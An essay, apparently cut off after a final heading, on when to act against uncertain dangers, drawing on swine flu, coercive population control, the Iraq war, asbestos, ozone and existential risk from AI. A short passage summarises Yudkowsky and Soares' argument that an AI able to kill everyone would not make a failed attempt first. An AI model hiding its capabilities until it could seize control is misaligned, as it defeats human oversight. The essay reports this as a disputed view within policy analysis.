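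The Center for Disease Control's advisers on immunisation met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent. They didn't compare their figures at the meeting. The adviser Russell Alexander asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to inject everyone to stockpiling the vaccine, but nobody answered.

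The centre's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum that presented the choice as "go or no go". Manufacturers needed a quick decision because they had to secure a supply of hens' eggs, in which they grow flu vaccine. The decision to vaccinate the whole population could have waited, but Sencer tied it to the same deadline. He also wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official replied that it was unknown. Mathews later recalled thinking that it had to be above zero and that this was "enough for action". That morning, five days after the advisers met, he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress gave it $135 million.

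Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December, when officials suspended it, about 45 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic had not appeared, but doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysis from which most patients recover. The Institute of Medicine's *Influenza Vaccines and Neurological Complications* reports that, of 1,098 patients identified across the country, 532 had received the vaccine before they fell ill. Investigators estimated that the vaccine caused 8.8 extra cases per million people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives 25 reported deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg's rate of one death per 2 million vaccinations yields a similar total of 22 or 23. The Institute of Medicine later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and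 Hansen and Tickner put the compensation at $83 million.

The worry was reasonable. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) reports that a panel of 15 experts in the spring of 1976 put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10 percent and expected any epidemic to resemble those of 1957 and 1968 more than that of 1918. The 1957 and 1968 epidemics had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion respectively. A 10 percent chance of a similar loss is an expected loss of $390–700 million, so a $135 million programme would pay for itself if it prevented between a fifth and a third of the damage. At 2 percent, the low end of the advisers' private estimates, it would have had to prevent nearly all the damage of an epidemic as costly as that of 1957. The vaccine's side effects don't change the conclusion about the March decision.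 The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans, so a 10 percent chance of a similar one means 3,300 expected deaths, compared with about 25 from the vaccine.

Officials erred mainly in how they handled the probability and in the measure they chose. Neustadt and Fineberg list seven failings, including overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, and "Premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". They think the government should have made the vaccine and prepared to use it, but started injections only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Waiting for a trigger would have saved little money, since GAO's *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977) shows that $100 million of the $135 million was set aside for buying vaccine. But it would have prevented the cases of paralysis, because the trigger would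 never have been reached.

Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile because the vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travel could spread the virus across the country in that time. This objection is serious, because in 1957 massive outbreaks began when only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had been given. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of the virus's return, but that might still have been too slow. Waiting for a trigger would therefore have cost lives if the pandemic had come. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years after publicly predicting a pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, also maintain that overreaction is the better error when lives are at stake,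 though they accept that starting vaccination because of Fort Dix alone is open to serious question. After months without another outbreak, the case for starting was much weaker in October than it had been in March, but without an agreed trigger, officials had no set point at which to reconsider.

### The Population Bomb and population control

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968) that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he doubted that India could feed itself by 1971, if ever.

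Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people at most in the 1970s, and war and bad government were among the causes. New varieties of wheat helped raise India's harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. World population has more than doubled since Ehrlich wrote, and food per person has increased. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) classes the book and Ehrlich's campaigning among actions based on "highly dubious predictions". Ehrlich expected the disaster within about a decade, so his warning was false rather than premature.

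Ehrlich has replied that *The Population Bomb* helped to prompt action and was, if anything, too optimistic. Concern about hunger did help attract funding for the new crops, but plant breeders had begun that work in Mexico in the 1940s, so it can't be credited to the book. Ehrlich also recommended much harsher measures to curb population growth. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause."

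India came close to such a policy in 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency. Officials had sterilisation quotas to fill, and some withheld pay, housing or licences from people who refused the operation. Police rounded up others. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in the year from April 1976, and a government commission later counted 1,774 deaths. The campaign also damaged voluntary family planning. In the year after Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, sterilisations fell below a million.

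In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly documents how foreigners encouraged the Indian programme. President Lyndon Johnson released food aid in small instalments in 1966 while pressing India to do more about population growth. The World Bank lent money for family planning, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised India's efforts during the emergency. This is good evidence that an international movement helped make the campaign possible, but it doesn't show that Ehrlich's book caused it. India had started its own population programme in 1952, and the movement Connelly describes is older still. Indian politicians, above all the prime minister's son Sanjay Gandhi, drove the compulsion of 1976.

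The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that a Chinese missile scientist, Song Jian, encountered European mathematical work on population in 1978. That work followed *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used computer models to warn of global collapse. Song's group calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each, and Greenhalgh thinks such figures helped persuade the leadership to limit most couples to one. Other scholars, including the sociologist Wang Feng, put more weight on the leaders' own political aims, and officials were already promoting one-child families before Song's projections circulated widely. Western alarm therefore probably gave Chinese leaders arguments and scientific prestige for a policy they had their own reasons to want.

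China's one-child policy also addressed a problem that was already shrinking. The average number of births per woman had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, before the limit took effect. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 14 million abortions and 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. The government kept the limit until the end of 2015, more than twenty years after births had fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

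Hunger in poor countries with fast-growing populations was a reasonable worry. Ehrlich erred in treating mass famine as almost certain, which made coercion easier to justify. The choice of sterilisation was a separate and worse error, because it could have done little about a famine in the 1970s even if the forecast had been right. Each prevented birth would have reduced demand for food over the next few years by only what one small child eats, whereas better wheat fed people within a season or two. Under the break-even rule, r was close to zero for the danger Ehrlich described, while the harm to the people sterilised was immediate.

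### The one percent doctrine and the Iraq war

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney replied that if there was a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

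By the break-even rule, a one percent chance of a nuclear attack justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. But treating that chance as a certainty, as the doctrine requires, overstates the value of prevention a hundredfold. Suppose a bomb would kill 500,000 people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $5 trillion, so removing a one percent chance of it is worth at most $50 billion, but the doctrine would justify spending up to $5 trillion.

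American leaders justified the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 largely by the danger that Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists. Before the war, the White House budget director estimated that it would cost $50–60 billion, but the Congressional Research Service later counted $815 billion by 2014. Nearly 4,500 American troops died, and the Iraq Body Count project documented more than 100,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians by the end of 2011. A one percent chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to an expected 5,000 deaths. At the same odds, the war would have had to prevent an attack that killed more than 10 million people to balance the civilian deaths alone.

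It is uncertain how far the doctrine explains the war. Cheney's remark was about Pakistan and al-Qaeda, and Suskind relied heavily on unnamed officials. In public, the administration put the probability far above one percent. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and according to an official intelligence estimate that October, it had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found only old chemical shells and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. So officials may have gone to war because they believed a mistaken estimate, because they thought even a small chance was enough, or for other reasons.

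The one percent doctrine discourages people from checking whether a threat is real. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. If officials will act on a one percent chance, an inspection can change their decision only by bringing the probability below one percent, and inspectors can rarely be that sure nothing is hidden. The doctrine also gives contradictory advice, like the version of the precautionary principle that Manson criticised. There was surely at least a one percent chance that an invasion would strengthen terrorist groups, so officials should have treated that as certain too.

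It was reasonable to worry about nuclear terrorism. The faults were an inflated estimate of Iraq's weapons, a rule that made the estimate almost irrelevant, and a war that nobody could undo when the weapons weren't found.

### Whether research and monitoring are harmless

Someone who favours early worry can reply that these harms came from mass vaccination, forced sterilisation and invasion. Studying a virus, breeding wheat and inspecting weapons sites hurt nobody in these cases. Some of this work also revealed mistakes or had lasting benefits. The monitoring of vaccinated people in 1976 exposed the side effect, and Neustadt and Fineberg credit the programme with giving the country its best disease surveillance system up to that time. If the danger is absent, a modest research programme usually wastes only a modest amount of money and some people's time.

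The reply is largely right, but research on a danger can create a new one. In April 1976 a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution in making live vaccines from the Fort Dix virus, because they might spread among people or animals. According to Dowdle, its members had heard that several researchers planned to develop such vaccines. A year later, a different H1N1 flu virus spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although H1N1 had disappeared from humans in 1957. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial the most likely source. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait associated with weakened vaccine strains. If the swine flu alarm prompted the work that released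 this virus, precaution caused the only pandemic of the episode. Nobody has shown that it did, but there is strong evidence that people released the virus by accident.

Flu research raised the same concern in 2011, when two laboratories announced that they had enabled H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in humans, to spread between mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the dispute and the moratorium that followed. Supporters said the work would help people recognise and prepare for dangerous strains in nature. But Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argue in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that these benefits had yet to appear while the risk of an accident remained. Most research on dangers, such as tracking asteroids or testing sewage for viruses, carries no comparable risk. The exceptions are projects that make or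 handle the dangerous thing itself.

Research and monitoring can also do harm by leading to drastic measures. Song's projections were research, and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons came from monitoring. In 1976 the advisers' private odds of 2 to 20 percent became a projection of a million deaths in five days. Dowdle would keep scientists' assessment of a risk separate from the political decision about what to do, so that politics doesn't distort the estimate. That might have helped with Iraq, but in 1976 the estimate was distorted on its way from the scientists to the politicians. Sencer and Millar want policymakers who understand both the assessment and the decision. A written probability and a statement of what evidence would justify each further step would have given Mathews something better to act on than "unknown".

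## What delay costs and what it buys

Waiting for better evidence would have prevented the injuries from the 1976 swine flu vaccine. But delay also does harm, much of it well short of catastrophe. Asbestos and ozone-destroying chemicals, two cases with unusually good records, show roughly how much.

### A century of asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg date the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a patient who said that nine others from his workroom had died at about the age of thirty. Murray described the case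 to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now said to take more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

Evidence that asbestos harmed workers built up slowly because hardly anyone looked for it. In 1917 British factory officials found too little to justify further action, but by 1918 American and Canadian insurers had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. The British government ordered a proper study in 1928. It covered 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more and in none of those with less than four years' exposure. Britain brought in the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931. They applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities prosecuted two offenders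 between 1931 and 1968.

Meanwhile, in 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Of their 47 patients, 45 had encountered asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, but imports into what is now the European Union (EU) did not peak until the mid-1970s. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999, a century after Deane's report, and the EU gave its members until 2005 to ban it.

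Around the turn of the century, Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the next 35 years. At €1 million a life, the higher figure comes to €400 billion, and removing asbestos safely from old buildings will cost billions more. Delay isn't responsible for all of this, since some people would have died whatever governments did in the 1960s. A Dutch study estimates that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases and saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so the numbers may be high, but the 28-year delay almost certainly caused heavy losses.

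A ban in 1898 would have been much harder to defend. Asbestos protected buildings from fire, and as late as 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But there were options short of a ban. Deane pointed out that reliable statistics of workers' deaths would be the only convincing proof of harm, and inspectors could have started collecting them. Better dust control then would also have prevented many cancers that nobody yet knew asbestos caused.

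### The ozone layer: late, but in time

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them popular from the 1930s for refrigerators and later for foam and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. They called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Such spray cans accounted for about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, and North America had eliminated nearly all of them by 1978. A few Nordic countries also acted, but most of the world didn't, and growth in other uses of CFCs offset the reductions.

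There were reasonable grounds for waiting to restrict CFCs. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, recall that not all scientists had accepted the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and that nobody could estimate the cost of replacing them without knowing what the replacements would be. Forecasts also suggested that, even if emissions continued, damage would not be noticeable until the mid-21st century. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. Every country has since joined it, and together they have ended almost 99 percent of the production and use of those chemicals.

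Governments regulated CFCs early enough to prevent far worse damage to the ozone layer. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated them. In that simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics collapsed to almost nothing by 2058, and by 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer. Two-thirds of the world's ozone layer would have gone by 2065, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full compliance with the Montreal Protocol would prevent about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths among Americans.

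The thirteen years between the warning and the treaty still did harm. Willi and colleagues calculated the effects of the whole world starting to replace CFCs in 1975. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would have peaked about 20 percent lower over the middle latitudes and 30 percent lower over the poles. The global ozone layer would recover about 20 years sooner and the Antarctic hole about 25 years sooner. CFCs also warm the climate, and by 2000 the world would have avoided emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 16 percent of the carbon dioxide it actually released in that period. These figures probably overstate what was achievable, because the researchers assumed that poor and rich countries would act simultaneously and that techniques companies announced in 1988–90 could have been ready in the 1970s.

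Even in this scenario, the ozone hole appears, because the two main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 and 100 years and people had released too much of them before 1974. The warning therefore came too late to prevent the hole but early enough to protect the ozone layer as a whole. Noticeable losses also began decades earlier than forecasters expected, so their forecasts made delay look safer than it was.

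The delay still affects the ozone layer over Antarctica. An international assessment in 2022, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), expected ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, though NOAA (2026) still expects a recovery later this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials, along with space debris, could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

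Luck played a part in this case, so it doesn't show that late action usually works. Farman, who co-discovered the hole, credits "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*. Shanklin (2010) recalls in *Reflections on the ozone hole* that staff at the British station that found the hole had not set out to track long-term changes in ozone. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low readings, but its software flagged them as probable errors. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If industry had happened to develop similar compounds based on bromine, he argued, a catastrophic hole could have opened worldwide in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

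### Why control gets harder

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. AI policymakers face a version of this known as the evidence dilemma.

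Asbestos fits the second half of the dilemma closely. The directors of Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, tried to suppress Doll's findings in 1955. Ten years later the company had its best year, making almost £9 million. Many American oil refineries were insulated with mineral wool by the 1940s and 1950s, but asbestos cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes. Asbestos was also cheap, because workers, their families and health services bore most of the cost of the diseases. When France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada, which mined it, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

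The first half doesn't fit well, because inspectors did foresee the harm. The question of who would pay did more to hold them back. The European Environment Agency notes in *Late lessons from early warnings* that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short term and clearly allocated, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. A factory owner in 1931 knew what a ventilation system cost, but the people it would save didn't know they would be the ones saved. Some delay that looks like waiting for evidence therefore produces no evidence.

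A late change can be easier than Collingridge's dilemma suggests once companies have a reason to make it, as happened with CFCs. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, describes how the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years, then changed sides when the manufacturer DuPont had profitable alternatives to sell. Chemists had developed and tested one important substitute, HFC-134a, in the 1970s, but nobody produced it commercially until after the treaty. Anticipating the treaty, AT&T needed only a year of research to find a cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of one CFC. The prospect of regulation, rather than the delay, seems to have produced the substitutes, and an earlier prospect of regulation might have produced them earlier.

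Haste also causes harm. The replacements that industry quickly adopted after 1987 included HCFCs, which still destroy some ozone, and HFCs, which spare ozone but warm the climate. In 2016 governments had to agree to phase down HFCs as well. In the 1980s, many American building owners rushed to strip out asbestos, and in 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency had to remind them that careless removal could create a danger where none had existed.

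Delay can also make cheap remedies unavailable. A paper on the ozone treaty, IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), describes precaution as "a limited-time opportunity that is lost by policy procrastination". Better dust control in asbestos factories in 1900 would have protected almost everyone who later worked there. By 1980 asbestos was in the walls of schools and hospitals, and the cheapest remedy left was to find it and manage it for decades.

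### What waiting buys

But people who wait may learn something that changes the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out how much that chance to learn is worth when one of the choices is irreversible.

Suppose a government can log an old forest for a profit of 10. If left standing, the forest will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds, depending on what a survey by biologists finds there. Its average value is 9, so logging now looks better than preserving it. But if the government waits for the survey, it can log the forest for 10 if it proves worthless and keep it if it proves to be worth 18, which averages 14. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than logging at once, a difference called the option value. It exists only because logging can't be undone. If a felled forest could be restored overnight for free, the government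 would lose nothing by logging first and reading the survey later.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result can support either taking precautions or waiting. They wrote about keeping nature intact, where the reason to act is that nobody can repair the damage. But precautions are often irreversible too, and governments have reason to wait before spending money they can't get back. A government that builds a spacecraft to push an asteroid aside can't recover the money if the asteroid would have missed Earth anyway.

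In 1996, Charles Kolstad compared two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and money spent on cleaner power stations cannot be recovered once they are built. Kolstad found that the permanence of the damage affects today's decision only if bad news might later make people wish they could take back past emissions because cutting future ones would not be enough. In his model the sunk investment mattered more, which favoured somewhat weaker controls at first.

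Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether the prospect of better science should make people more careful in the meantime. Even without strict irreversibility, it pulls in two directions. People who will know more later can adapt better, so they have less reason to hold back now. But they may also want to leave themselves room in case the news is bad. For a standard family of preferences, the second effect wins only if

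−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

where u is the benefit people get from consumption and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. The left side measures prudence, the urge to save against an uncertain future, and the right side is twice people's aversion to risk. With the utility function economists use most often, this holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1, and many estimates are higher. So expecting to learn more is not, in general, a reason for more caution now.

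Existential risks are an extreme case of both results. Nobody can adapt after extinction, and any survivors of an existential catastrophe would certainly wish they could undo whatever caused it. With most precautions, the only thing that can't be recovered is the money spent. But some precautions are themselves dangerous and hard to reverse, and the argument for keeping options open counts against taking those.

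### How good late action has to be

Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and would do damage worth 1,000. A precaution costs 10 and prevents all the damage if people take it now. Never acting leads to an average loss of 100, so the precaution easily passes the break-even test. But people could also wait until they know whether the danger is real, and act only if it is.

If late action works just as well, waiting is by far the best choice. People take the precaution, which costs 10, only one time in ten, so waiting costs 1 on average, compared with 10 for acting at once. If late action works only half the time, the precaution still costs 1 on average, but people also face a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000. That adds 50, bringing the average cost of waiting to 51.

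If late action works with probability s, waiting costs 1 + 100 × (1 − s), which is less than 10 only if s is above 91 percent. With p for the probability of the danger, L for the loss and C for the cost of the precaution, waiting is better if

s > 1 − C(1 − p)/(pL)

The answer depends heavily on the other numbers.

| Probability of danger | Cost of precaution | Loss | Late action must work more than |
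|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 91% of the time |
| 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000,000 | 99.991% |

At a probability of 1 percent, the precaution costs as much as the average loss it prevents, so acting early gains almost nothing. If the loss is a million, waiting makes sense only if late action is nearly certain to succeed. Anyone who would wait for proof of an existential danger is assuming that late action is nearly certain to work, unless the precaution is very expensive or the danger very unlikely.

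The example assumes that the early precaution always works, which favors early action. If it works only half the time, late action has to work only 41 percent of the time for waiting to be better. If a warning is premature, so that early action would achieve nothing, waiting is always better. Lead time matters so much because the comparison depends on how much effectiveness people lose by waiting. The example also favors waiting, because rushed remedies tend to cost more. If the late precaution costs 50 instead of 10, and the early one always works, the late one has to work more than 95 percent of the time for waiting to be better.

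Preparation can make waiting safer. Suppose people could spend 2 now on preparations that raised the success rate of late action from 50 to 99 percent. Waiting would then cost 4: 2 for the preparations, 1 for the precaution and 1 for the remaining risk. That is less than the cost of either acting fully now or waiting unprepared.

### Whether the evidence comes in time

The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the truth. In practice, waiting succeeds only if the evidence appears in time, people act on it, and the remedy works. If each of these has a 95 percent chance of happening, waiting costs about 15 in the original example, about 50 percent more than acting at once.

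Evidence can lag behind a danger even when it is already killing people, as happened with asbestos. The diseases take 10 to 40 years to develop, so doctors in the 1950s were counting the victims of dust from decades earlier. Manufacturers could reply that their factories were now cleaner. Often they were, but nobody could tell whether they were clean enough for another 20 to 40 years, when manufacturers could give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". They also describe a case of survivorship bias. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, a group that excluded the colleagues who had died of asbestos disease.

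The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that clear evidence would be enough even if it came. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to see whether alarm is appropriate, and the others are doing the same. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly solves this social problem. Once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

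He expects no such signal before AI matches human ability in all areas. Each advance will be open to dispute, and respectable people will keep waiting for someone else to worry first. Nobody can count on the experts closest to the work to see what is coming, either. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told Orville it was fifty years away.

Optimists reply that small disasters will warn people of larger ones. In many fields, minor accidents are much more common than major ones, so people will probably see several before the worst case. Investigating one crash after another made aviation very safe. A serious but survivable disaster that draws attention to something worse is now called a warning shot.

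Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any smaller disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say the real problem was misuse and the world needed better AI for defence. They add that people can learn from an accident only if they understand the machine. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable causes to particular wires, materials and cooling lines. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot do the same for a model that misbehaves.

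These arguments are strongest for dangers that might appear at full scale without a smaller version first, and they depend on a disputed view of how AI would behave. They apply less to pandemics, where small outbreaks are common and resemble large ones. Past outbreaks also offer some evidence about whether warning shots lead to action.

The Option Space looked at whether such events led to international agreements, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events from several industries and the policies that followed. The results vary widely.

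| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | Tighter US safety rules, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | More ultraviolet light in the far south | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, perhaps 9,000 later ones | Two treaties within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | About 800 deaths | Stronger international health regulations, 2005 |
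| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | An estimated 130 later cancer deaths | A non-binding international plan; Germany and Japan shut reactors |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | About 11,000 deaths | No new binding agreement |
| COVID-19 | Millions of deaths | A pandemic treaty in 2025 with no means of enforcement |

The response plainly didn't depend on how many people died. The Option Space suggests that agreements followed when five things were in place: a trusted institution, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with matching interests, and a remedy ready to use. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and radiation detectors showed clearly where the fallout came from. After COVID-19, countries quarrelled over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The explanation is plausible, but it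 comes from the same few cases it explains, so those cases can't also test it. Treaties are also an imperfect measure of success. The two that followed Chernobyl oblige countries to notify others of an accident and to help afterwards, but those duties don't make accidents less likely.

Some shocks also led to action on the wrong problem. AI Impacts notes that mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, though the two had little to do with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq, which some officials already wanted before the attacks of September 2001 and which had little to do with them. AI Impacts found that COVID-19 had led to no significant change by 2023 in policy on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident was at least a possible cause of the pandemic.

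The ozone hole is the most encouraging example, but its influence is easy to overstate. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before the discovery of the hole was published. AI Impacts nevertheless lists the convention among the discovery's results. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole had little influence on the Montreal talks, because scientists hadn't yet proved what caused it. The 1987 treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs. They agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, after measurements had confirmed the cause of the hole. The discovery probably strengthened and sped up a response that was already under way. Without the preceding decade of research and diplomacy, the world might have taken much longer to respond.

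People can also agree in advance on what will trigger an alarm. Astronomers have agreed to issue a formal notice when an asteroid more than about ten metres across has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that mark in January 2025. Observatories around the world tracked it, and within a month they had lowered the estimated chance of an impact in 2032 to almost zero. This worked because astronomers can calculate the probability and nobody profits from denying it. When a danger's probability can't be measured, governments would have to agree beforehand on some other event that obliges them to act, and companies that stood to lose money would have a strong reason to argue that it hadn't happened.

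## Which work is worth doing long in advance

Some work has to be under way before there is any warning, while other work goes better once the danger is close enough to understand clearly. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to distinguish the two kinds in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for people who expect to spend decades reducing such risks.

### Nearsightedness and the reasons to start early

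Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. It may turn out that AI was not the greatest danger, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The researcher couldn't have known this, but could have relied less on luck by waiting.

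Four effects favour starting early. The first is what Ord calls course setting. A group training specialists for the wrong danger wastes less if it changes direction sooner. The second is self-improvement, because people who acquire skills, influence and good organisation early can use them for longer. The third is growth, which means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting early could yield a hundred hours of work later. The fourth is serial depth, which matters when each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

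Ord is least sure about serial depth because the business examples he knows span a couple of years at most. Asteroid deflection is a stronger example because extra money at the end can't replace the years a deflected asteroid needs to drift off course.

Ord also gives rough estimates of these effects. Specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He gives no data for either figure, but the first is easy to reach. Early research may address the wrong danger, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others would have done, or take far more effort than it would with later tools. If each of these has an independent 45 percent chance of making the work worthless, only about 9 percent of its expected value remains. If each chance is 20 percent,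 about 41 percent remains, and the case for waiting is much weaker.

Effort invested in growth takes about ten years to multiply tenfold at 25 percent a year, and 24 years at 10 percent. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives that range for the past growth of effective altruism, the movement Ord belongs to. Ord thought there was time for this growth because he counted on 25 to 35 years. He based that on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers.

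He therefore advised building up general resources first, such as money, influence and committed people, and moving towards specific research later. Nearsightedness is less of a problem with general resources because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter, which is a form of option value.

### How the advice has held up

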